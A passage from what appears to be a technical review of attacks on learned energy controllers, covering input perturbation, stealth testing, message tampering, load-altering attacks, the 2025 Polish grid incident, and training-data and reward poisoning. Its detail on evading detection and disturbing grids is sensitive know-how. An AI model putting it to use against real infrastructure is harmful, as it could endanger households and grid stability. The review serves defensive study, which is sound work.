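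The first attack caused errors two to three times as large as the second attack did, but it cost the factory much less because it tended to raise or lower all the prices together. The factory has to use the same total energy each day, so adding €20 to every hourly price raises the cost of every possible schedule by the same amount, and the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. Reversing the order of the prices does change the schedule.

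Without an attack, flexible scheduling saved between 3.2% and 8.3% of the electricity bill, depending on how much spare production capacity the factory had. When Kortmann and Cramer kept the input changes small enough to escape a person's notice, the factory retained about 90% of its savings. They chose this limit by looking at plots of the data, so the limit might differ for an automatic check. At five times the limit, the reversed price curve wiped out the savings of the most flexible factories. Above about three and a half times the limit, the more flexible factories lost more because they adapted their schedules more closely to the false prices.

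### Early results from voltage and topology control

Chen and colleagues' 2021 experiments, which the previous section used to compare learned and predictive controllers, also included random noise and a smaller grid. The table gives the average reward over 200 tests, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and A2C (advantage actor-critic) are standard training algorithms. The limit on input changes is 0.05, measured on the rescaled inputs.

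| Grid | Controller | No attack | Random noise | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 connection points | Predictive control | −0.67 ± 0.9 | −0.71 ± 0.9 | −0.73 ± 0.9 |
| 6 connection points | PPO | −0.13 ± 1.2 | −3.11 ± 4.2 | −5.91 ± 5.0 |
| 6 connection points | A2C | −0.31 ± 0.6 | −0.76 ± 1.1 | −3.06 ± 1.4 |
| 39 connection points | Predictive control | −1.41 ± 0.7 | −1.55 ± 0.8 | −2.44 ± 0.9 |
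| 39 connection points | PPO | −2.91 ± 1.1 | −1.72 ± 1.8 | −15.44 ± 12.5 |
| 39 connection points | A2C | −1.42 ± 1.0 | −2.22 ± 2.1 | −8.21 ± 6.1 |

Chosen errors did more damage than random ones in every row, but the PPO results suggest that this policy was already fragile. On the small grid, random noise caused about half as much loss as chosen errors did. On the larger grid, the policy did better with noise than without it, which should not happen with a well-trained controller.

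The standard deviations are large because some tests went much worse than others. With 200 independent tests, the average of −15.44 would still be accurate to within about two points, so the random choice of tests cannot explain the fall from −2.91. Random variation in training is harder to rule out, because Chen and colleagues used only three random seeds (the starting values that determine how a training run unfolds), and two policies trained by the same method can differ considerably.

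They also tried to overload one particular line in the small grid. The false readings led the PPO policy to charge a battery during peak demand, and the line stayed overloaded for more than eight hours of a 24-hour test. This result is more informative than the change in average reward because it shows which equipment would be overloaded and for how long.

In the topology task, chosen errors reduced the average total reward from 202 to 42, while random noise reduced it only to 169. Chosen errors also cut the average survival time from 17.9 time steps to 4.9. The controller was weak even without these errors. The do-nothing controller described earlier lasted about 850 steps on the small contest grid, although Chen and colleagues may have used a harder one. The reported spreads are also puzzling. With random noise, survival is given as 14.41 ± 495.1 steps, but 200 non-negative numbers with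 that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 204. The figures after the ± sign may be variances, which would make the standard deviation a more plausible 22 steps.

Some actions were much easier to disturb than others. In the 39-point grid, the attack hardly affected the active power of two generators. In the topology task, the policy gave nearly equal scores to its best few options, so a small error could change which one ranked first.

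### Attacks on a home battery

Broda-Milian and colleagues trained policies to manage one house's battery in CityLearn, using recorded data from Californian homes. Each test covered a simulated year of hourly decisions. Of the policy's 31 inputs, six encode the time, 17 mostly describe the weather, and eight describe the building, its battery and the price of power. Fifteen of the 31 are forecasts of weather or price for 6, 12 or 24 hours ahead. The study assumes the attacker can write false values into the policy's observation. An attacker who instead tampered with the data at its source would need access to the weather and price feeds as well as the meters in the house.

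The first policy chose among 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging. The table shows its results relative to the same house with no controller, which scores 1. Ramping measures how much the house's power draw changes from one hour to the next.

| Condition | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Untargeted attack, first method | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
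| Untargeted attack, second method | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Attack aimed at the worst action | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any action other than the original one. These attacks changed about 99% of the policy's actions, but raised consumption by only 3% to 6%. Often the policy charged a little more or a little less than it would have without the attack.

For the strongest attack, the researchers trained a second policy to waste as much electricity as possible. At each step, this policy picked the worst action, and the attack searched for errors that would make the battery policy take it. Consumption more than tripled, but the errors were about ten times as large as in the untargeted attacks. These errors moved the temperature readings by several degrees every hour, so anyone looking at the data could have seen that something was wrong.

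Broda-Milian and colleagues then developed an attack between these two extremes. It is designed to turn charging into discharging, or the reverse (the bifurcation in the paper's title), at whichever level is easiest to reach. They compared it with a direct attack that used the same search method and the same budget of 0.05. Against a policy that could choose any charging power, the direct attack reversed 27% of decisions and the new attack reversed 95.7%. Consumption rose to 1.02 under the direct attack and 1.24 under the new one, both worse than the score of 1 for a house with no controller.

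The researchers describe white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk. These attacks do assume the most knowledge an attacker could have, but a given attack can still fall short of the worst case. In their tests, a fairly simple search method outperformed a more sophisticated one. A policy that withstands the attacks in one study may therefore fail against a better search with the same budget.

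### Smaller errors and the choice of actions

To make the attack harder to notice, the researchers lowered the budget to 0.03. They left the time and the solar output unchanged and allowed only a tiny error in the house's net consumption. They also kept every value within its valid range so that, for example, sunlight could never be negative. Keeping values in range reduced the attack's effect by more than a third. In the linear example, 23 inputs can still be changed by up to 0.03, and the largest change in the action falls from 0.465 to about 0.345.

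They tested this attack on one discrete policy, which chose among fixed levels, and two continuous policies, which could choose any power. SAC (soft actor-critic) is another standard training algorithm. In the table, adversarial regret is the increase in each score.

| Policy | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PPO, continuous | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
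| SAC, continuous | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

The SAC policy used nearly 10% more electricity under attack and the discrete policy about 3% more. Both started from a score of about 0.88, where a house with no controller scores 1, so the attacked SAC policy still used slightly less than an uncontrolled house. The attack cancelled around 70% of the SAC policy's saving and about 20% of the discrete policy's. For a single household this is a modest financial loss. The rise in daily peaks under SAC could matter more if it happened in many houses at once, but CityLearn cannot show the effect on the grid.

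The two PPO policies are the better test of whether fixed levels help, since they share a training algorithm. The comparison is still not exact, because the continuous version needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward to reach a similar consumption. Fixed levels have a clear advantage only for consumption and peaks. Ramping worsened slightly more for the discrete policy than for SAC.

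One possible explanation is that every error shifts a continuous output slightly, and when the policy is charging or discharging gently, a slight shift is enough to reverse it. With fixed levels, the battery switches from charging to discharging only if a discharging option ranks above every charging option. Small errors can easily swap neighbouring levels, but this does little harm.

If this explanation is right, a fixed list of options protects a controller only when the options that are easiest to confuse have similar effects. This is true of 20 levels of battery power, but it may not be true of switching actions in a transmission grid, where two options with almost equal scores may send power along entirely different routes. Chen and colleagues' topology controller also chose from a fixed list, and it lost 79% of its reward. The battery result therefore does not support a general rule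 that discrete policies are safer.

### Whether the false readings look genuine

Broda-Milian and colleagues tested whether the small budget hid their attack. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical method that measures how much two sets of observations differ and estimates the probability that both come from the same source.

The researchers first had to establish how much one set of genuine data differs from another. The test raised an alarm when they compared one month of true readings with the next, and even when they compared odd hours with even hours, because weather and electricity use follow seasons and daily routines. They eventually split the 24 hours of each day at random into two groups of 12, and repeated this 100 times. A year of true observations differed less from the same year with the 0.03 attack than the two groups differed from each other in any of the 100 splits.

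Passing this test is weaker evidence of stealth than it may seem. Each false observation is very close to the true one for the same hour, so the two sets match almost item by item, whereas the paired groups of genuine data contain different hours and can be expected to differ more. The test does show that the attack barely changed the overall distribution of readings, and a defender who checked only that distribution would miss it.

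The attack was much easier to detect in the changes from one hour to the next. The same test, applied to the size of these changes, gave a probability of 0% that the true and false data came from the same source. The attack calculates its errors separately for each hour, so a reading may be 0.03 too high at noon and 0.03 too low at one o'clock, which adds 0.06 to the apparent change. Outdoor temperature normally changes smoothly, so many such jumps over a year stand out.

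A single jump in the readings would rarely reveal the attack, because 97.6% of the hourly changes in the attacked data stayed within the range found in genuine data. The test used a whole year of readings and compared them with the true values. A real operator has only past data for comparison, which can differ from today's for innocent reasons, such as a new electric car in the household. An attack lasting one evening might end before the pattern became visible, so a practical detector has to work with far fewer readings and without raising constant false alarms.

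### Attacks through a copy, random noise and robust training

Broda-Milian and colleagues also attacked the policies using an imitation trained on recorded behaviour. With a budget of 0.05, this raised the discrete policy's consumption score by only 0.03. Cancelling the controller's whole benefit took a budget of about 0.13 for the discrete policy, 0.06 for SAC and 0.05 for the continuous PPO policy. All three budgets exceed 0.03, the level above which the researchers found attacks statistically detectable in CityLearn. An attacker who lacks the policy's parameters therefore either does less damage or runs a greater risk of detection.

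Random noise needed almost ten times the budget of the imitation attack to change as many actions, and even at 0.2 it had no significant effect on consumption. In Chen and colleagues' small grid, however, noise of 0.05 badly affected one policy. A battery can correct a slightly wrong choice in a later hour, whereas their voltage task penalised every overloaded line and every voltage outside its limits. The quality of the trained policies may also explain part of the difference.

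Broda-Milian and colleagues tried to make the discrete policy more robust by training it in alternation with a second policy that falsified its inputs. The resulting controller lost less performance in every attack they tried, and against the imitation attack its extra consumption was less than half that of the ordinary policy. But it used more electricity when not under attack, and under one of the untargeted attacks it still used more in total than the ordinary policy did. The researchers advise against this training as a general defence against white-box attacks in CityLearn, but think it could suit a hydroelectric plant or a large storage site, where a successful attack could affect the power grid.

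### Evidence from wind farms, microgrids and charging

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison between random and chosen errors. A turbine leaves slower, disturbed air behind it, and turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind can steer this wake past the turbine behind. In the study, a policy learned to do this for two simulated turbines. Its training included random sensor errors, some of them constant biases as large as any error an attacker could later introduce. The attacker was another learned policy, which observed the true state and chose errors to reduce power output.

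In the worst case, the farm produced 39% less power than it would have without steering. In one test, the attacker made the rear turbine appear to produce no power, and the policy ordered turns so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine, according to Quick and colleagues. Training with random errors had not prepared the policy for errors of the same size in a harmful combination. A policy trained against learned attackers still gained 7.9% in its worst case.

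The attacker here could introduce large errors, up to 4 metres per second in wind speed readings when the true speed was 6 to 7, and up to half a megawatt in power readings. Errors that large would lead even a sensible controller to make poor decisions, so some of the loss comes from the false readings themselves and not from the network's sensitivity. The errors could change by at most a tenth of their maximum every ten seconds, so they would probably be harder to catch with a check on step-to-step changes than the CityLearn errors, which could jump. Quick and colleagues tested each pairing in only five wind conditions, without turbulence, and warn that other training seeds would almost certainly give different results.

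Newer studies of microgrids, small local networks that can run separately from the main grid, find the same trade-off between damage and stealth as the earlier ones. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) simulated a policy that chooses from a fixed set of actions to keep voltage and frequency stable. Subtle manipulations that depended on the state of the system significantly degraded control while evading conventional monitoring. Large sensor attacks left the controller unable to observe the system at all, but operators could detect them more easily. The study also covered attacks on commands and on the reward during training, so its results do not isolate the effect of small input errors, but they are further evidence against assuming that a fixed set of actions is enough protection.

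Attacks on heating and vehicle charging can cause other kinds of harm. In *PEARL*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues warn that false sensor data in a smart home can endanger residents' health and safety as well as raise their energy costs. A study of a heated home therefore has to measure more than the electricity bill, because an attack that saves energy by leaving rooms cold would count as a success if the controller were scored only on consumption. *PHANTOM* (2025) examines false data injection against a system that coordinates electric car charging stations, where one false input can affect more than one charger.

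Coordination can also spread a local error. *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* simulated a microgrid with 14 connection points, cut off from the main grid, in which learned policies jointly controlled the voltage of six small generators. The policies worked satisfactorily under normal conditions, but false measurements and direct changes to the voltage targets sent to the equipment both disrupted their coordination and made the voltage unstable.

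## Compromised communication, altered commands and attacks on many devices at once

A policy often runs in a different place from the equipment it controls, receiving readings and sending commands over a network. An attacker on that network can hold back, replay or alter messages, including commands that the policy chose correctly. If the network serves thousands of batteries or chargers, the attacker may also control enough power to disturb the grid.

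### Delayed, dropped, replayed and altered messages

In training, the simulator normally shows the policy the current state and then carries out exactly the action the policy chooses:

$$a_t=\pi\big(O(s_t)\big),\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,w_t)$$

$O$ turns the state into an observation, $f$ is the simulator's rule for computing the next state, and $w_t$ stands for outside influences such as the weather. Each attack in the table breaks part of this arrangement.

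| Attack | What the policy receives | What the equipment does | Training assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | True readings from an earlier moment | Follows commands that suit the earlier moment | The observation describes the present |
| Drop | A gap, which software has to fill | Keeps its last command or returns to a default | Every reading and command arrives |
| Replay | A recording of genuine readings | Follows commands that suit the recorded period | The next observation reflects the last action |
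| Altered reading | A false value | Follows commands that suit the false value | Readings contain only ordinary errors |
| Altered command | True readings | Does something the policy did not choose | The chosen action is the one carried out |

If an attacker delays the Portuguese battery's charge reading by an hour while the battery charges at 40 kW, the reading is 19 percentage points too low, so a full battery appears to be at 81%. The policy may then keep commanding it to charge. When the battery later discharges, the delayed reading is too high, and the policy bases its commands on energy the battery no longer holds.

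A one-second delay would make no difference to this battery, but it can reverse the effect of a fast controller. Generators in one region can swing against those in another, and a damping controller pushes against each swing. If its measurements arrive $d$ seconds late and a full swing takes $T$ seconds, the useful part of the push is proportional to $\cos(2\pi d/T)$. With a two-second swing, a half-second delay leaves no damping, and a one-second delay makes the controller push in the same direction as the swing.

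*Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a controller for this task to limit the worst oscillations. On a test grid with 68 connection points, it outperformed conventional delay-correction methods when their delay estimates were wrong. The paper states that the approach should also help against cyberattacks, although an attacker can choose the most harmful delay or keep changing it. Even without an attacker, random delays and lost messages can destabilise controllers designed for ideal timing, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026).

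When a reading goes missing, the effect depends on how the software fills the gap. If it repeats the last reading, the controller acts on increasingly old data. If it enters a zero for a missing charge reading, the battery can look empty. If the attacker blocks commands instead, an inverter that keeps following its last order to discharge will continue until the battery's own protection stops it.

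Replayed readings are harder to recognise because every value is a real measurement from an earlier time. If the attacker replays readings that all the meters took at the same moment, they also agree with each other and can pass the grid's consistency check. Suppose the recording shows the battery falling from 90% to 20% over an evening, but tonight the battery actually starts at 30%. The policy orders much the same discharge as before, and because its actions no longer affect the readings it receives, they still show energy in reserve when the battery runs out early.

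An attacker who alters commands does not need to falsify the policy's inputs. Reversing the sign of the Portuguese policy's output turns a command to discharge at 80% of full power into a command to charge at 80%. The next reading correctly shows a fuller battery, but the policy's eight inputs do not include its last command, so it cannot compare the two. It will probably command another discharge, which the attacker can reverse again. Making the policy less sensitive to false inputs cannot help, because its inputs are accurate. Separate software could compare each command with the measured response, but an attacker who also replays old readings can hide the difference.

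The last protection is then the battery's own electronics, which prevent overcharging, excessive discharge and overheating (Murlidharan, Ravulakole and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Battery Management System*, warns that an attacker who compromises these electronics could falsify the reported charge, and that tampering with temperature control could in the worst case cause an explosion. These electronics therefore have to be out of reach of anyone who can alter the commands.

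### One false participant among several learned agents

In a multi-agent system, several policies each control part of a network and exchange messages. Agent $i$ chooses its action from its own observation and the messages it receives, $a_i=\pi_i(o_i,m_1,\dots,m_n)$. An attacker can alter messages on their way to one agent, or take over an agent and use it to mislead the others. Researchers call an agent Byzantine if it may send anything, including different false messages to different recipients.

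Under a simple sharing rule, one false participant can pull the others toward the value it reports. Suppose four generators share a load equally, each running at 50% of its capacity, and each repeatedly moves to the average of the other three reports. An attacker takes over one generator and makes it always report 90%. The three honest generators move to 63% after one round, 72% after two and 78% after three. Their gap to 90% shrinks by a third each round, so they converge on the attacker's figure although none of them has a faulty sensor.

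*Mitigation of Cyberattacks through Battery Storage for Stable Microgrid Operation* (2022) describes this kind of spread in microgrids under conventional distributed control. Learned policies do not follow a fixed averaging rule, but those trained only on correct messages have had no training in handling false ones.

An attacker can do damage by altering only some of the messages sent to a single agent, as Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) showed in *Finding the Weakest Link*. Their attacker knew the parameters of the agents' learned policies and used the gradient to rank the messages. For a linear policy, this would mean adding up the absolute weights attached to each message and choosing the message with the largest total. In almost all scenarios, altering messages chosen this way did at least as much damage as altering random ones. The full set of techniques also selected which agent to attack,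 when, and with what aim, and it improved the attack in half of 30 scenarios. The tasks were navigation, a pursuit game and a traffic junction, so the results show a general weakness of learned communication but don't indicate how much damage to expect in a power grid.

Energy experiments have to model the power lines between agents as well as the communication links, because electrical disturbances also spread between agents. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) simulated four linked microgrids based on standard test networks with 30 and 118 connection points. The microgrids' learned agents train together by exchanging model updates. The attacker coordinates false readings that escape the usual bad-data checks, and their effects spread through both the power lines and the shared learning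 process.

To defend the system, the agents learn when to change parts of its configuration and when to isolate a microgrid. The software that combines their model updates discards extreme values and gives less weight to participants that raise false alarms. Peivand and Nosratabadi report that these defences contained the disruption and protected the shared learning, while dispatch still took cost into account. Isolating a microgrid stops disturbances from spreading through power lines, which filtering messages cannot do.

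In the 2022 microgrid study, a supervisory controller isolates a compromised generator by disconnecting it and cutting its links with its neighbours, so the microgrid loses that generator's power. An attacker who could make an uncompromised generator look compromised would cause the same loss without taking it over. Identifying compromised participants is difficult even in simulation. In *BARD-MARL* (2026), an experiment with learned traffic signals, attackers controlled 10% to 30% of the junctions, and the detectors were given the true percentage in advance, which a grid operator would not know.

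*PHANTOM* simulates an attack on car charging by two coordinated learned agents. One chooses which charging stations to attack and for how long. The other falsifies charge, voltage, demand and frequency readings to cause the largest deviations it can without triggering the detection thresholds.

### Why the number of devices matters

A load-altering attack changes electricity demand by taking control of many devices or one very large one. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes at first from the rotation of the generators. They slow down, and the grid's frequency falls at an initial rate of

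$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the shortfall in power and $E$ is the energy stored in the rotating machines.

A 5 kW home battery that switches from full discharge to full charge raises demand on the grid by 10 kW. If 100,000 homes do this together, demand rises by 1 GW. The attacker gets this full increase only if the batteries are discharging at full power, because idle batteries would add half as much and batteries already charging at full power would add nothing.

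In a 50 Hz grid with 200 gigajoules of stored rotational energy, a 1 GW shortfall makes the frequency fall at first by 0.125 Hz per second, compared with 0.26 Hz per second in a grid with 96 gigajoules. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) reports that Great Britain's operator now aims to keep at least 96 gigajoules, down from 140 in 2022. Wind and solar farms generally add little rotational energy, so the same attack can do more harm on a windy or sunny day.

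ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning*, from the association of European transmission operators, defines the reference incident as the largest instantaneous imbalance that a grid is designed to handle. European Union rules set it at 3,000 MW for Continental Europe. The 100,000 batteries would cause an imbalance a third that size, so matching it would take 300,000.

Operators of the continental European grid traditionally sized their fastest reserves to cover 3,000 MW in either direction, as the Italian regulator ARERA (2025) explains. In December 2025 they adopted a probabilistic method, according to Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*. Under either method, the grid should be able to manage an attack of 1,000 MW if the reserves are available and no large power station has just failed. The margin is smaller in separate grids such as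 those of Great Britain and Texas.

Learned control could make it easier to attack many homes at once. If a manufacturer runs the same policy in every battery, a false price or forecast sent to all of them could change many of their decisions without the attacker having to compromise each battery separately. The batteries would not all respond alike, since they hold different amounts of energy and serve different households. A virtual power plant sends commands to its whole fleet, so altering those commands would give the attacker more exact control than falsifying prices or forecasts. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) considers both altered commands and false data.

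### How much altered load would cause a blackout

The best-known estimate of the extra demand needed to cause a large blackout is very low. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who switches on internet-connected heaters and air conditioners across the Polish grid during its 2008 summer peak. The grid model has 3,120 connection points, 3,693 lines and about 21 GW of demand. In the simulation, a 1% rise in demand, or 210 MW, led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand. Such a rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners at 1 kW each, or 21,000 home batteries if reversing each one adds 10 kW.

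Overloaded lines, rather than the frequency, caused the failures. Power stations automatically raised their output to meet the extra demand, and the new flows exceeded the limits of some lines. The simulation disconnected those lines, their power moved to others, and the failures spread.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, dispute this result. The earlier simulation removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rating, but a real line can carry a moderate overload for some time. The simulation also left out automatic load shedding, which disconnects selected customers when the frequency drops too far and so relieves the generators and lines. Operators must keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single large component. Texas, with a peak demand of about 70 GW, held at least 2,700 MW in reserve for this reason, nearly four times what a 1%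 rise in demand would require. Huang and colleagues conclude that the Polish model did not seem to meet this standard even before the attack.

They ran their own simulations on a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. A 1% rise in demand triggered no protection, and a 10% rise caused 5% of demand to be disconnected automatically. The strongest attacks could split the grid into separate parts but did not black it out.

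In one test by Huang and colleagues, an attacker controlling a fifth of all demand first raised consumption and then cut it sharply, and the frequency of the 60 Hz grid settled at about 61.7 Hz. They note that generators do not disconnect immediately at this level, but under their own settings generators disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz. The test was therefore closer to failure than they suggest, and the outcome depends on how quickly operators could bring the frequency down.

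They also assumed that the attacker's devices were spread evenly across the grid. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) found that spreading them evenly rarely works. An attack on a few weak, neighbouring points succeeds much more often, because distant power stations cannot deliver enough power to the affected area and shedding load evenly across the whole grid does little for a local shortage. The attacker has to know where the weak points are at that moment, since a random choice would almost always fail. In a test grid with 39 connection points, only five or six of the 9,139 possible sets of three gave good results.

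Maksud and Lakshminarayana's study of Great Britain gives more moderate thresholds than either side of the dispute over Poland. They raised demand near London in a model of the transmission grid, which carries about 40 GW. An increase of 660 MW lowered the frequency below its normal operating range, 900 MW below the legal limit of 49.5 Hz, and 1,027 MW to 48.8 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins. With 500 MW of grid batteries responding to the frequency, load shedding began only at 1,541 MW.

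| Simulation | Sudden rise in demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, Soltan and colleagues | 210 MW (1%) | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand lost |
| North American grid, Huang and colleagues | 823 MW (1%) | No protection needed |
| North American grid, Huang and colleagues | 8,227 MW (10%) | 5% of demand disconnected |
| Great Britain without batteries, Maksud and Lakshminarayana | 1,027 MW (2.6%) | Load shedding begins |
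| Great Britain with 500 MW of batteries, Maksud and Lakshminarayana | 1,541 MW (3.9%) | Load shedding begins |

The British case without batteries is too pessimistic for today's grid, where batteries are the main source of fast response. In the model, each megawatt of battery raised the load-shedding threshold by about one megawatt, whether the researchers added 400, 500 or 600 MW. When a battery is compromised, the grid loses that support and may also have to supply the power the battery draws.

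These studies suggest that a 1% rise in demand is unlikely to cause a national blackout in a grid with working protection and adequate reserves, but they do not rule out serious damage from a larger or better-placed attack. The reassuring results also assume that the protection itself is safe from attack. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* that frequency control and load shedding depend on communication networks too. They built a simulator that models the grid and its communications together.

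### Attacks timed to the grid's own response

An attacker who watches the grid's frequency and switches devices in time with it may need much less power than one who switches them at random. *From Balance to Breach* (2025) simulated a grid battery that charges or discharges to correct frequency deviations. Random changes in consumption made the system unstable once they reached half the battery's power. In another test, random changes pushed the frequency out of its normal range. The attacker then changed consumption to push the frequency in the same direction as the battery's correction, so the two together overshot. Changes of only 15% of the battery's power were enough to make the frequency swing rapidly between values outside the normal range.

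This qualifies a conclusion that Broda-Milian and colleagues drew from their home-battery experiments in CityLearn. They expected rapid changes in a building's demand to have little effect on grid stability unless total consumption or peaks also rose a lot, and they thought a blackout would require many victims or one very large consumer, such as an industrial park. Their simulation used one-hour steps, so it could not include oscillations that last seconds.

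A data centre is one such large consumer, and an attacker may not have to break into it. *Bit2Watt* (2026) considers a paying customer who starts and stops heavy computations to make the centre's power draw fluctuate. The customer needs no special privileges, and the fluctuations can interfere with the controls of nearby solar panels and batteries. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) adds that computers rented at several sites in a region can act as a single load on the grid. A learned controller nearby would receive true readings and its commands would not be altered, so checks for false data would not detect the attack.

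### What attackers have reached in practice

On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, published the official account in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

The attackers entered the farms' systems through internet-facing remote-maintenance devices, which did not require a second proof of identity. Much of the equipment still had its factory passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers that link each farm's substation to the local grid operator, so the operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating, and the national grid remained stable.

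CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk. Losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, consistent with the simulations in which reserves cover modest losses. At the large heating plant, attackers had been active for months, but security software blocked their attempt to destroy data.

The attack on a second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, did stop physical equipment. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attackers from a wind farm into a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. The network let any connected device contact any other, so the attackers were able to reach a controller at the plant. They explored the plant's systems for about a week, then switched several industrial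 controllers into stop mode. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, but staff restored them quickly enough that customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The plant's owner at first blamed the shutdown on maintenance contractors. A learned controller could add to this kind of confusion, since engineers might mistake the effects of an altered command for those of a badly trained policy.

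Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attack to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska believes that mobile network settings similar to those in Poland are common in other countries, and US agencies warned that factory passwords are a problem across manufacturers, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

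Attackers can reach home devices by other routes, such as the phone apps and online accounts that owners use to control them. They have already taken over household devices in the numbers needed for a load-altering attack. Soltan and colleagues note that the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, grew to about 600,000 devices within a few months. But these were mostly cameras and routers, which use very little power, and the attackers used them to flood websites with traffic.

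No publicly documented attack on an energy system appears to have involved a learned controller. The equipment that CERT Polska describes at the Polish farms and the second heating plant was conventional. But the attackers reached the kind of devices that would carry a learned controller's readings and commands. If a policy had been balancing supply around those 30 farms, it would have lost their readings while they were still generating. If software had replaced the missing readings with zeros, supply would have appeared to drop suddenly, and the policy might have ordered replacement power that the grid did not need.

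## Attacks on training data, models and software

An attacker can also tamper with a learned controller before it enters service. The effects of a false reading fade once the attacker stops sending it, but a flaw in the policy remains until someone retrains or replaces it. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on machine learning in power grids, found much less research on tampering with training than on false inputs during operation, because most researchers assume that training is secure.

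### Poisoned historical data

Data poisoning means altering the examples a model learns from. The attacker needs write access to those examples somewhere between the meters and the training program. An archive of past measurements typically sits at level 3 of the Purdue model, next to the business network, so an intruder from that network may reach it before reaching any live controller.

Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, tested poisoning on neural networks that decide how much each power station should produce. Operators often solve this problem, known as optimal power flow, every 15 minutes, and a network trained on solved examples can approximate the solution much faster than the solver. The researchers generated 200 examples from a test grid with 200 connection points, then changed the demand figures by up to 75% in the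 directions that most increased the networks' errors.

One network had learned the grid's limits only through penalties for violating them. Poisoning raised its average error from 11% to 220% of the optimal value, and its answers went from almost meeting the limits to violating them by a wide margin. Another network, which corrects each answer in a series of small steps, violated them by slightly more. The last network passes its answers through a calculation that always puts them within the limits, so its answers also moved away from the optimum but never violated a limit.

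Allowing the attacker a 75% change is a generous assumption. The researchers argue that such changes were hard to see in their data because most values were small, but an operator who compared the demand figures with billing records would probably notice them. They also assumed that the attacker knew the training data and roughly how the networks worked.

Ordinary validation can miss poisoning because engineers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same dataset. If an attacker altered the data before the split, the test examples contain the same errors, and a model that has learned those errors scores well. Readings from a separate source would give a fairer test.

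Controllers for single buildings may depend on very little data. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (Russo, 2021) studies poisoning at the KTH Live-In Lab, a test building in Stockholm. Russo fitted a ventilation controller with three adjustable parameters to January data from an empty apartment. The evaluation used data from February, when one person lived there. With one reading every nine minutes, a full month is about 5,000 time steps, so anyone able to edit that one record could influence the whole controller.

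### Falsified rewards and price responses

Changing the reward can do more harm than changing the observations. If an attacker swaps the night and peak prices throughout the Portuguese battery's training data, the policy may still learn the right rule, which is to buy when the observed price is low. If the attacker swaps them only in the reward calculation, the policy learns to charge at peak times. Ten kWh bought at the peak cost €2.00 and later replace about €0.81 of night-time purchases, so the site loses €1.19 on a cycle that should have earned €0.90.

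The training program would report this policy as profitable because it calculates profit from the falsified reward. Recalculating the bill from the actual tariff would expose the problem immediately. This check is easy for a fixed tariff but much harder when the reward depends on how customers respond to prices.

*Adversarial poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning-driven energy pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gave an early result on poisoning. It studied a learning agent that sets electricity prices in microgrids and tries to increase its profit. The agent learns from trajectories, which are recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards. The attacker controls a small fraction of the microgrid controllers that supply these trajectories, and alters every trajectory from those controllers to reverse the direction in which the agent would adjust its policy.

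A simplified calculation shows how a few participants can have a large effect. Suppose the honest trajectories suggest an average adjustment $g$, and a fraction $p$ of all trajectories suggest $-kg$, where $k$ measures how far the attacker exaggerates. The overall adjustment is

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,k\,g = (1-p-pk)\,g$$

If the attacker controls 5% of the trajectories and does not exaggerate ($k=1$), learning slows by only 10%. With $k=10$ it slows by more than half, and above $k=19$ the agent learns in the wrong direction.

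Gunn and colleagues likewise found that their attack slowed learning significantly and that larger changes made the agent operate at a loss. Customers paid more for energy and used their batteries less, and peak demand rose. An operator could easily mistake slow learning for an ordinary training problem.

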